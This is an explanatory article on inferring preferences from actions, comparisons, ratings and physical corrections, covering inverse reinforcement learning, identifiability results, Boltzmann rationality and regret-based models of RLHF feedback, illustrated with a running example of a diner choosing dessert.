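# Inferring what someone wants from statements and feedback as well as actions

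## Why actions alone leave several answers open

Preference inference is the problem of working out what a person, an animal or a machine wants from evidence about it. People give some information about what they want when they act, compare options, correct, instruct and answer questions. Researchers have worked longest with actions. In economics, a revealed preference is one inferred from choices that have consequences for the chooser. In machine learning, the corresponding field is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high score, and IRL reverses this by inferring the score from the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its first formal statement and described the full set of scores that would make a given behaviour optimal.

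Inferring what people want from their actions is useful because people can often do a thing well without being able to write down what makes it good. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field alongside an older related field in econometrics. The largest real-world application they know of is a model of route choice fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model used the roads travellers took to infer how they trade distance against traffic, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Inference from actions can therefore work, but only under assumptions that the actions themselves do not supply.

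### The basic terms

Suppose Ana eats lunch in the same canteen every day and chooses cake or fruit for dessert. Over many months, she chooses cake 88% of the time. What does she want?

A *reward function* scores outcomes or courses of action by how much the agent wants them. Ana's can be just two numbers, one for cake and one for fruit. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as a single lunch or a drive across town. A *policy* fully describes what an agent does in each situation, including what it says. Ana's policy includes choosing cake with probability 0.88 at this counter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, with all its biases, limits and errors.

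The observer sees at most the policy and wants the reward function, and to reason backwards from one to the other he needs some assumption about the planner. The simplest assumption is that the agent always takes the best option, but then Ana's lapses into fruit make no sense unless she likes the two desserts equally. Most work therefore uses a softer assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, under which an agent chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it, Ana's case comes out as

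P(cake) = exp(β × r(cake)) / [exp(β × r(cake)) + exp(β × r(fruit))].

The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0, Ana picks at random, and as β grows, her chance of taking the dessert she wants more approaches 100%. If β is 1 and cake is worth 2 more to her than fruit, she takes cake with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), or about 88%.

The formula fits two explanations of the other 12% equally well. Ana may take fruit by mistake, or she may take it on days when she really wants fruit. Econometricians, who use the same formula, favor the second explanation. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, people always choose what is best for them at that moment, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see passing shifts in taste.

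Given the observer's assumption about the planner, the reward functions that fit the evidence make up the *feasible set*. A quantity is *identifiable* if, with unlimited data of a given kind, every reward function left in the feasible set would give it the same value. IRL has trouble with identifiability for three reasons, which are not equally serious.

### Rescaling, and too few situations

The mildest reason is that the units of reward are arbitrary. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. They compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. They also put constant rewards in this class, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes may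 do anything, so no observation can rule out a constant reward. Scale matters a little more under Boltzmann rationality, since a gap of 4 at β = 1 would have Ana taking cake 98% of the time. But a gap of 4 at β = 0.5 gives 88%, the same as a gap of 2 at β = 1, so her choices show which dessert she prefers but fix only the product of β and the gap.

A more substantial problem arises when the observer has watched the agent in too few situations. Amin and Singh describe an agent on a grid that always walks by a shortest route to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y, though less, and pass through y whenever a shortest route to x allows. Both explanations predict the same walk in the first layout of walls. The experimenter could then move the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. If the agent goes to y, it places some value on y.

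Observing an agent in more environments can narrow down its reward function. If the agent is optimal, the action it takes in each state must be worth at least as much in the long run as any other available action, which gives a set of linear inequalities on the reward function. A new environment adds inequalities, so the feasible set, which contains the reward functions that satisfy all of them, can shrink. It can shrink very fast if an experimenter is free to design any environment. In Amin and Singh's procedure, she first offers the agent direct choices between many pairs of states at once, halving the list of candidates until she finds the best state and the worst. For each remaining state, she then offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. This identifies the reward function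 up to its units, and the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the error she will tolerate.

A method confined to a single maze can misjudge what squares are worth by a large margin. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing, even the best such method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

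Similar results hold for agents who are noisy in a known way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that observing such an agent in a single environment identifies the reward only up to a "potential", a quantity attached to each state that the agent in effect gains on arriving and loses on leaving, so its choices stay the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting the future, leaves only a constant unknown. However, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if the environment has exogenous variables, features such as the weather that change regardless of what anyone does, no number of experts with the same goal is enough to identify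 the reward in full.

How much this matters depends on what the reward function is for. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that many existing algorithms could ignore the ambiguity because every member of the feasible set worked equally well for their purposes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that, for the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but there is no such guarantee in a new one. Stopping at 88% is therefore enough for a caterer who only has to stock Ana's counter, but not for someone planning her meals in another city.

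### When the agent's rationality is unknown

All of these fixes assume that the observer knows how the agent turns wants into actions. The three accounts of Ana below drop that assumption. The numbers are illustrative, and β is 1 throughout.

| Account | What Ana wants | How she comes to choose | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Cake (2) over fruit (0) | Her beliefs are true and nothing distorts the choice | 88% |
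| H2 | Fruit (2) over cake (0) | At the counter, temptation adds 4 to the pull of cake | 88% |
| H3 | Fresh fruit (2) over cake (0) over spoiled fruit (−2) | She wrongly believes that the fruit is spoiled | 88% |

In each row, the option she takes more often is ahead by 2 at the moment of choice, so the formula returns the same figure. Ten more years of lunches would make the estimate of the 88% more exact but wouldn't help show which row is true. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) has a short proof of the general point. If two possible worlds generate exactly the same record of behaviour but the person prefers different things in each, any procedure that works from the record alone must give the same answers with the same probabilities in both. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it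 is wrong half the time or more. A friend who has to bring Ana a dessert and knows only her lunch record is in this position.

Accounts like H2 and H3 are plausible. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what he values. The paper presents a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. One simulated agent sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another walks towards a noodle shop, possibly because it does not know that the shop is closed. From three episodes in which an agent ended up with doughnuts twice and at the café once, the program inferred a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café. A model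 without temptation inferred that it preferred doughnuts. The researchers also showed 120 people the first agent's walk, along with earlier trips suggesting that it liked the café. Participants gave the highest rating to the explanation that the agent had given in to temptation.

This is good evidence that people reason about error when they judge what others want, but weaker evidence that actions reveal the error. The figure of 0.59 is not far from even odds, and it rises if the program initially assigns a lower probability to random noise. More importantly, Evans and colleagues had chosen in advance which kinds of error an agent could have and how temptation affects it, with the pull of a reward growing steeply as the reward gets close.

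Changing Ana's situation, as Amin and Singh changed the walls, does not separate the three accounts if her planner is unknown. Suppose she orders dessert at nine in the morning, well away from the counter, and chooses fruit. This supports H2 only if the observer already assumes that the morning choice is the clear-headed one. Ana may instead want cake but order fruit because a colleague collects the orders and she would like to seem healthy, in which case the morning choice is the distorted one. In the grid, every new observation reduced the feasible set because the assumption of optimality turned it into an inequality. When the planner is unknown, the observer can revise it to fit whatever Ana does, so the set of rewards stays as large as it was.

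The observer also can't safely choose a planner just because it looks reasonable. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent who is still finding out how to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's regrets become negligible over time, he can learn its favourite action in each state but, in general, nothing about how it ranks the others. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality, he can bound his error for the whole reward function, but that assumption is stronger and may be false. Skalse and Abate find that slight errors in modelling how much the agent discounts the future, or how the environment responds to its actions, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

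### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this worry into a theorem. They assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, so further watching would teach him nothing. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function. For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the observed policy. This planner produces Ana's behaviour whether her reward function is a love of cake, a hatred of cake or a love of stamps.

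The paper uses an earlier result on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever a helper does on Ana's behalf, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy would. The helper cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with Ana's actions.

A natural reply is that most of these planners are absurd and that a sensible observer would prefer simple explanations. This is how other fields usually escape theorems of the kind. The surprising part of the paper is that it does not work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question, and then exhibit three pairs that fit any policy whatever:

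- a planner that ignores reward and simply follows the policy, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward function that gives −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

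In Ana's case these amount to saying that she wants nothing and moves by habit, that she wants exactly whatever she happens to do, and that she dreads whatever she happens to do and always does it. (The formal setting has deterministic policies, but it can imitate random-looking ones like hers.)

These pairs are absurd but very short. For any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function outputs the policy, and specifying that step takes only a few extra symbols. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs is just the policy plus a few symbols, so they are all close to the minimum length.

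A more troubling pair comes from taking the correct pair, flipping the sign of its reward function, and flipping its planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour is the same. Applied to H1, this yields an Ana who prefers fruit by 2 and chooses, with some noise, whatever she likes less. The description is about as long as before, so a preference for simplicity gives no principled ground for choosing between what a person wants and its exact opposite.

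Opposite rewards can also fit the same act without any such perversity. In an example from the paper's appendix, a poker player with a very strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money and be judging her opponent's cards by the odds. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers.

### What is proved and what is argued

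The proof that any reward fits any policy needs no conditions. The proofs about simplicity assume that the programming language used to measure length can express a few basic operations briefly, such as flipping a sign or picking the largest of several numbers. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because one could always invent a language in which the right answer about Ana is a single character. Ordinary programming languages very plausibly meet the condition. However, explanations that are "close" in length can still differ considerably in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of length halves an explanation's starting probability, so a difference of ten bits, which is trifling between programs, changes that probability by a factor of about a thousand. The proofs don't show which explanations such small differences favor.

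Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the *reasonable* pair, the one matching human judgements of what Ana wants and where she slips, is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments. First, a reasonable pair has to include the size of every bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, a reasonable pair has to include answers to questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Third, people have searched for a simple theory of human rationality for a very long time without finding one.

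If any of the arguments matters, I think it is the middle one. The sizes of the biases affect behaviour, so the policy may already contain much of that information. A failed search is only suggestive, as the authors say. Disagreement between judges does point to information that is not in the policy, but how much it adds depends on how many choices they disagree on, and the authors give no count.

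A preference for simplicity does not lead the observer to the right answer, whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, the preference favours wrong answers, and if it is false, the right answer is still only about as simple as the wrong ones. The observer therefore needs a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what counts as wanting or as error that observation alone cannot supply. One example is that people seldom choose what they like least, which rules out the explanation that Ana always takes the dessert she likes less. Boltzmann rationality is another. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since their judgements of one another's wants and mistakes often agree. The result about simplicity implies that they can't have got these assumptions from watching behaviour and preferring simple explanations.

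That leaves H1, H2 and H3, which are all ordinary accounts of a person at a dessert counter. An assumption strong enough to choose between them would have to be about Ana in particular. Most people in the friend's position would instead ask her whether she likes the cake, whether she wishes she ate less of it, and what she thinks is wrong with the fruit. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* allows that direct and reliable declarations of preference can separate worlds that no record of behaviour can. Reliability matters because the friend can't learn anything from Ana's answer without some view of how her answers depend on what she wants, and answering is itself something Ana does.

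## Comparisons and ratings as choices between options

The easiest question the friend can ask Ana is which of two desserts she would rather have. Her answer is a *comparison*, and the standard way to learn from it is to treat it, like her behaviour at the counter, as a choice that roughly follows what she wants. Jeon and colleagues extended this idea into a general model of feedback, in which someone who answers a question, pushes a robot aside or switches it off has chosen one of several things she could have done. To learn about her reward function from that choice, an observer needs to know the *choice set*, the options she chose from. He also needs a *grounding*, a rule that maps each option to the trajectories it stands for, because a reward function scores trajectories, not words or button presses.

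In a comparison, the observer knows the choice set, which is the two trajectories on offer, and each trajectory stands for itself. When he instead watches Ana drive across town, the choice set is every route she could have taken, and he has to guess which routes those are. If he includes a good road that she has never heard of, he will wrongly infer that she dislikes it.

Given a choice set and a grounding, the model is Boltzmann rationality again:

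P(c) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′)),

where R(c) is the average reward of the trajectories that option c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. To update his beliefs, the observer multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that the formula gives to the option she picked, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

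This gives the friend a way to separate the three accounts of Ana. Suppose he phones her in the evening and asks whether she would rather have cake or some fruit that he guarantees is fresh. If her answers follow what she wants with β = 1, she names the fruit 12% of the time under H1, where she really prefers cake, and 88% of the time under H2 or H3. Hearing "fruit" therefore multiplies the odds of H2 against H1, and of H3 against H1, by about 7.4. He then asks about the canteen's own fruit. Under H3 she thinks it is spoiled and usually names the cake, while under H2 she usually sticks with fruit. A few phone calls can therefore separate the three accounts, which ten years of lunches could not, provided that temptation affects her at the counter but not on the phone, and that she doesn't adjust her answers to please him.

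### Where the formula comes from

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann form by assuming as little as possible about how people choose. They start from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. In their version, a person's average reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount ε. Many patterns of choice fit this assumption. Suppose Ana can have cake (worth 2), yoghurt (1) or fruit (0), and her average shortfall is 0.425. She might take cake about 79% of the time and fruit the rest, or cake 57.5% of the time and yoghurt the rest.

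An observer who knows only the shortfall has no grounds for assuming either pattern. Under the principle of maximum entropy, he chooses the most spread-out pattern that fits what he knows, with spread measured by −Σ P(c) log P(c). Maximising this with the average reward held fixed makes log P(c) equal to a constant plus β × R(c), which is the Boltzmann formula. In the example, it gives cake 67%, yoghurt 24% and fruit 9%. β is whatever number produces the known shortfall. As ε approaches 0, β grows without limit. If ε equals the shortfall of someone choosing at random, β is 0. If ε is larger than that, β is negative, meaning the person tends to pick the worse option.

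Jeon and colleagues conclude that the formula adds no assumption beyond the shortfall. That is right about the observer's uncertainty, but it isn't evidence about how people err. The derivation constrains only reward, so in the resulting model mistakes depend only on reward, and two equally good options are equally likely to be chosen, however tempting one of them is. The derivation is also unnecessary when there are only two options, since a gap of 2 and a shortfall of 0.24 already imply that Ana errs 12% of the time. If her shortfall stays constant, β changes with the gap. With a gap of 4, she would err about 6% of the time, which corresponds to a β of 0.69 instead of 1. A β that fits her choices between desserts may therefore be wrong for her choices between jobs.

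### How one answer halves the candidates

If β is very large, the person almost always picks the best option, so her answer becomes a constraint that the reward of her choice is at least as high as that of any other option in the choice set. This is easiest to picture when reward is *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of a few measurable features. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. The reward function has three unknown weights, for being on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. The robot shows its owner a path over the rug and a path around it, and she picks the path around.

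Subtracting the features of the rejected path from those of the chosen one gives three differences. The constraint requires the weighted sum of these differences to be at least zero. The weights that satisfy it lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Since the overall scale of the weights doesn't affect the order of the paths, each candidate can be represented as a point on a sphere centred on the origin, and the constraint rules out half of that sphere. The remaining half contains reward functions that penalize the rug to various degrees. But both paths end at the goal, so the difference in that feature is zero, and the owner's answer doesn't show whether she wants the robot to reach the goal.

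Later answers halve the set again only if their planes pass through the middle of what remains. Ten perfect halvings would leave about a thousandth of the original set. In one experiment, Jeon and colleagues had a program look for questions that would split the set this way. For each pair of paths, the program considered how many candidates would remain after the less informative of the two possible answers, and it picked the pair that left the fewest.

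With this method, a single mistaken answer permanently rules out the correct candidate. If β is moderate, an answer only lowers the probability of the candidates it contradicts, and later answers can raise it again.

### What mistakes reveal

Mistakes are also useful. Dividing the Boltzmann probability of choosing A over B by the probability of choosing B, and taking the logarithm, gives

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β × [r(A) − r(B)].

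The left-hand side is the log-odds, which the observer can estimate by asking the same question many times. If Ana chooses A 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, their logarithm is 1, and A is worth 1/β more to her than B. A rate of 88% means a difference of 2/β, and 50% means no difference.

An observer who doesn't know β can't tell how large these differences are, as at the dessert counter, but he can compare them. If Ana prefers cake to fruit 88% of the time and fruit to yoghurt 73% of the time, the difference in reward between cake and fruit is about twice that between fruit and yoghurt, whatever β is, as long as β is the same for both questions. The formula then predicts that she will prefer cake to yoghurt about 95% of the time. If the observed rate is 80%, no assignment of rewards to the three desserts fits, and the model is wrong. A rate near 95% is weaker evidence that the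 model is right, because her choices would fit the formula too if a bias added a fixed amount to the appeal of each dessert.

A person who never made mistakes would reveal less, because her answers would only rank the desserts and asking again would add nothing. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove the general result that, with unlimited data, comparisons with Boltzmann noise narrow the reward function down further than comparisons without noise. However, they warn that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise, since mistakes must become rarer at just the rate the formula describes as the gap between the options grows. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, mention a well-known earlier study that simulated human error by giving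 the wrong label to 10% of comparisons, however large the gap. Someone who erred this way would always have a 90% chance of choosing the better option, so her mistakes would not show how much better it was. An observer who fitted the Boltzmann formula to her answers would conclude that all the gaps were the same size.

### What comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what remains unknown when a person has made every possible comparison infinitely many times and the observer knows her β. They find that what remains unknown depends on what she compares.

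| What she compares | Her answers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of behaviour of any length, including a single step against nothing | Boltzmann | Only the reward of steps that can't happen |
| Whole trajectories from the start | Boltzmann | The reward of steps that no trajectory reaches, and a potential that is equal at all starting states |
| Stretches of any length | Never wrong | The reward of impossible steps and the scale, and in some environments everything about possible steps except their order and which are worth zero |
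| Gambles between whole trajectories | Never wrong | The reward of unreachable steps, a potential that is equal at all starting states, and the scale |

The potential in the second row is the same kind of quantity that an observer can't recover by watching a noisy agent in one environment. Suppose we assign a number Φ(s) to every state and add γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the value of reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Over a whole trajectory, what each step adds for arriving in a state is cancelled when the next step leaves it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. If Φ is the same at all starting states, both trajectories in a comparison change by the same amount, so comparing them doesn't reveal the potential. A shorter stretch stops partway, so the potential of its last state doesn't cancel,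 and comparing such stretches does reveal it.

These theorems imply that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave less uncertainty about the reward function than noisy behaviour in the same environment. Suppose the canteen sells a surprise dessert that turns out to be either cake or fruit. How often Ana orders it depends only on its average value to her, so raising the value of one outcome and lowering the other to keep the same average wouldn't change her orders. If the friend asks her to compare a lunch that ended with cake and a lunch that ended with fruit, he learns about each outcome separately. This matters when the odds of getting cake change. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned only from an agent's behaviour is essentially unconstrained wherever actions have new consequences.

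As with actions, most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants the best course of action in the same environment. The exception is noiseless comparisons in an environment that involves chance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, gives an example in which an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is worth more than 10. A person who never errs ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so her answers don't show whether to gamble. Asking her to compare the gamble itself with the safe option settles it, which is why the fourth row of the table leaves so much less ambiguity than the third.

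All of these results assume that people produce their answers the way the model describes. Without that assumption, reversed rewards fit Ana's answers as well as they fit her lunch choices.

### Ratings, praise and punishment

The friend can't tell from a comparison whether Ana likes both desserts or neither. If she instead rates cake 8 out of 10 and fruit 6, he appears to have both a zero point and a unit, which comparisons tend to lack. Metz and colleagues treat ratings in this direct way. They fit a reward function by minimising the squared error between its total over a stretch of behaviour and the score that stretch received. For comparisons, they use the Boltzmann formula.

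A program simulated the raters in these experiments by dividing the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and giving each stretch of behaviour the number of its band. Agents trained on the various kinds of feedback performed competitively in several of the ten test environments, so ratings are usable if people give them in roughly this way. But a person's 7 has no such fixed meaning. Two people can agree on every comparison and still give different scores, and one person's standard can drift during a long session. Comparisons are popular partly because researchers assume people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones.

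Ratings also fit awkwardly into the general model. Ana has chosen a number from a set of ten, but it isn't obvious which trajectory a 7 stands for. Jeon and colleagues propose an answer for the simplest case, where a person can only reward (+1) or punish (−1) a robot for what it has just done. The literal reading is that +1 and −1 are amounts of reward. They reject it, citing experiments in which people rewarded and punished according to how well an agent did *relative to their expectations*. In their model, +1 stands for what the robot did and −1 stands for what the person expected it to do, so that

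log [P(+1) / P(−1)] = β × [r(what happened) − r(what she expected)].

Praise is thus a comparison with an option that the observer can't see. Suppose Ana gives each canteen meal a thumbs up or a thumbs down, with β = 1. In her first week she expects a meal worth 1 and gets one worth 3, so she gives it a thumbs up 88% of the time. A year later she expects meals worth 5, and the same meal gets a thumbs up 12% of the time. A cook who takes the ratings at face value will wrongly conclude that she now likes the meal less. Her ratings depend only on the difference between the meal's worth to her and her expectation, so the cook needs an independent estimate of her expectation to infer the meal's worth.

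### Summed reward or regret

When people compare two options, both are in plain view, but researchers disagree about which property of the options people compare. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, called segments, and a program infers a reward function from their judgements. Nearly all of this work assumes that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead prefer the segment with less *regret*, which measures how far it departs from the best possible behaviour.

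If chance plays no part, a segment's regret is

V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)],

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given state onwards. A segment made up entirely of optimal actions has zero regret. Suppose that every step costs 1 and an agent starts five steps from its goal. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are indifferent. The first segment has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, and with β = 1 the regret model predicts that people choose the first 98% of the time. In another of the paper's examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has cost anything so far, so the speeding car has the higher sum.

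When chance plays a part, regret measures how each action compares on average with the best one available, so it ignores luck. Buying a losing lottery ticket therefore involves the same regret as buying a winning one. People who judge by regret are judging decisions, not the outcomes that summed reward measures.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify which policies are best, with or without noise. Comparisons based on summed reward can fail to do so, as in the noiseless gamble. They can also fail because the two segments in a pair normally have the same length. Adding 1 to the reward of every step then raises both sums equally and changes no answer, but it can completely change which policy is best. If each step has a reward of −1, an agent should hurry to its goal, but if each step has a reward of 1, it should stay away from the goal forever.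 Skalse and colleagues get a more favourable result for summed reward because they allow comparisons between segments of different lengths, where an added constant no longer cancels.

If people judge segments by regret and the observer thinks they are adding up rewards, he can still learn a function that recommends the right actions, provided that the world is deterministic and he has enough data. In such a world, a segment's regret with the sign reversed equals the sum, over its steps, of the step's reward plus V(next state) minus V(current state), which is the true reward with a potential added. Some pairs must also differ in length, to pin down the constant that could otherwise be added to every step's reward. But his description of what people want will be wrong, because he will think they want to get nearer to the goal for its own sake.

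To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per step. The participants then compared pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They scored each model by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer, so lower is better. Guessing at 50% had a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the summed reward model and 0.57 for the regret model.

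Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, by a small but clear margin. In terms of probability, these losses mean that summed reward typically gave 54% to the answer people chose and regret gave 57%. Either most of the comparisons were close or people were doing something that neither model captures. Better evidence that people considered more than summed reward comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward. Even among these, people tended to favour the segment that had improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. When a program learned reward functions from the answers, regret led to near-optimal driving more often if there were few comparisons, and with larger sets both models did so every time. Summed reward achieved this only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had gathered purely to improve its performance.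 Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random.

The regret model also asks more of people. To judge a decision, they must know what the best decision would have been, and they will be less reliable about this in fields where they lack expertise. Their mistaken beliefs about what was possible then enter the data as if they were preferences. (Both models also assume that people see everything relevant in the segment, which evaluators who see only part of what happened do not.)

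### Training people to fit the model

One response to this dispute is to look for a better model of how people judge, and another is to change how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, with three interventions tested mostly in the same delivery game. They showed people each segment's summed reward or regret, trained people to work it out themselves, and changed the wording of the question. The table below compares each treated group with a control group. A "yes" means the treated group's answers fitted the target model better.

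| Intervention | Target | People (treated / control) | Did answers shift towards the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure on screen | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people in the same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, then switch games | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
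| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No difference |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant |

The first intervention can't work outside the laboratory, since anyone who could display the true figures wouldn't need to ask people for their judgements. It does show how suggestible people are, because the researchers never told them to use the figures. In the training intervention, participants learned to calculate the figure, went through a worked example, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs each. When they had to apply this training to a new game with a spaceship, the regret-trained group's judgements were no closer to the regret model than the untrained group's. The researchers suspect fatigue, and also note that untrained people were already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room to improve.

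Rewording the question was the lightest intervention. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to add up rewards, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements of regret. They then repeated the experiment with ten people per group in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. One group saw the decision-making question again. The other saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make people weigh the rewards on the path and the prospects at its end, luck included. Neither wording shifted answers significantly towards its target, but the "start with" question unintentionally shifted them significantly towards regret.

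These results are suggestive but call for caution. The groups in the training and wording experiments were very small, and the statistical tests treated each answer as a separate observation, although one person's 50 answers are hardly independent. Many participants also failed the checks on attention and understanding. The researchers excluded and replaced 33 of 60 people in the first wording experiment and 19 of 49 in the first training experiment. Those 19 included nine of the 19 people in the control group and nine of the 19 trained on summed reward, but only one of the 11 trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. A better fit also doesn't guarantee a better result. A program did worse when it learned from the people trained on summed reward than when it learned from the control group, which the researchers attributed to the summed-reward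 model's problems with identifiability.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions are meant to change only how people turn what they want into answers, not what they want. This is easy to accept in the delivery game, because the experimenters had told everyone what each square was worth. People bring their own wants to most other questions, so there are no assigned values against which to check whether training changed their answers or the wants behind them. Better conformity to the model after training also doesn't show that the model was right about untrained people. But if training gets everyone to answer the same well-defined question, an observer can interpret the answers with less guesswork, even if people would have answered a different question without it.

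The choice of question therefore matters, because either kind alone leaves out part of what someone wants. People who attend only to immediate outcomes will approve of the car speeding towards the wall, while people who attend only to the quality of decisions give no sign of whether they would rather win or lose the lottery. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking both kinds of question and combining the answers. Ana's friend might ask her which of two lunches she enjoyed more and which was the better decision. If she says she enjoyed the one with cake more but the one with fruit was the better decision, he learns more than he would from either answer alone. He still has to decide which answer to rely on when choosing a dessert to bring.

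## Corrections and interventions

The friend learns from a comparison only if he thinks of the question to ask. People also offer evidence without being asked, by stepping in when something goes wrong. Suppose a robot carries Ana's coffee across a table, 40 cm above the surface, and she pushes its arm down because she wants the cup lower. A conventional controller treats her push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the push as evidence about her reward function and replan the rest of the task.

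### From a push to new weights

In Bajcsy and colleagues' model, reward is again a weighted sum of features, such as the height of the robot's arm, minus a penalty for Ana's effort. The grounding of a push is the whole path she seems to want. They construct this path by holding both ends of the planned path fixed and letting the point she pushes drag its neighbours along.

Suppose the path consists of five points, all 40 cm above the table, and Ana pushes the middle one down by 20 cm. In the version that Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) use in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the displacement shrinks evenly towards the ends, so the points move down by 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0 cm. The robot then treats this new path as a roughly rational choice:

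P(new path) ∝ exp(w · Φ(new path) − λ × ‖new path − old path‖²).

Here w is the list of weights, Φ adds up each feature along a path, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the effort penalty, which grows with the square of the distance between the two paths. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with β absorbed into the weights. The choice set is every path she could have pushed the robot into.

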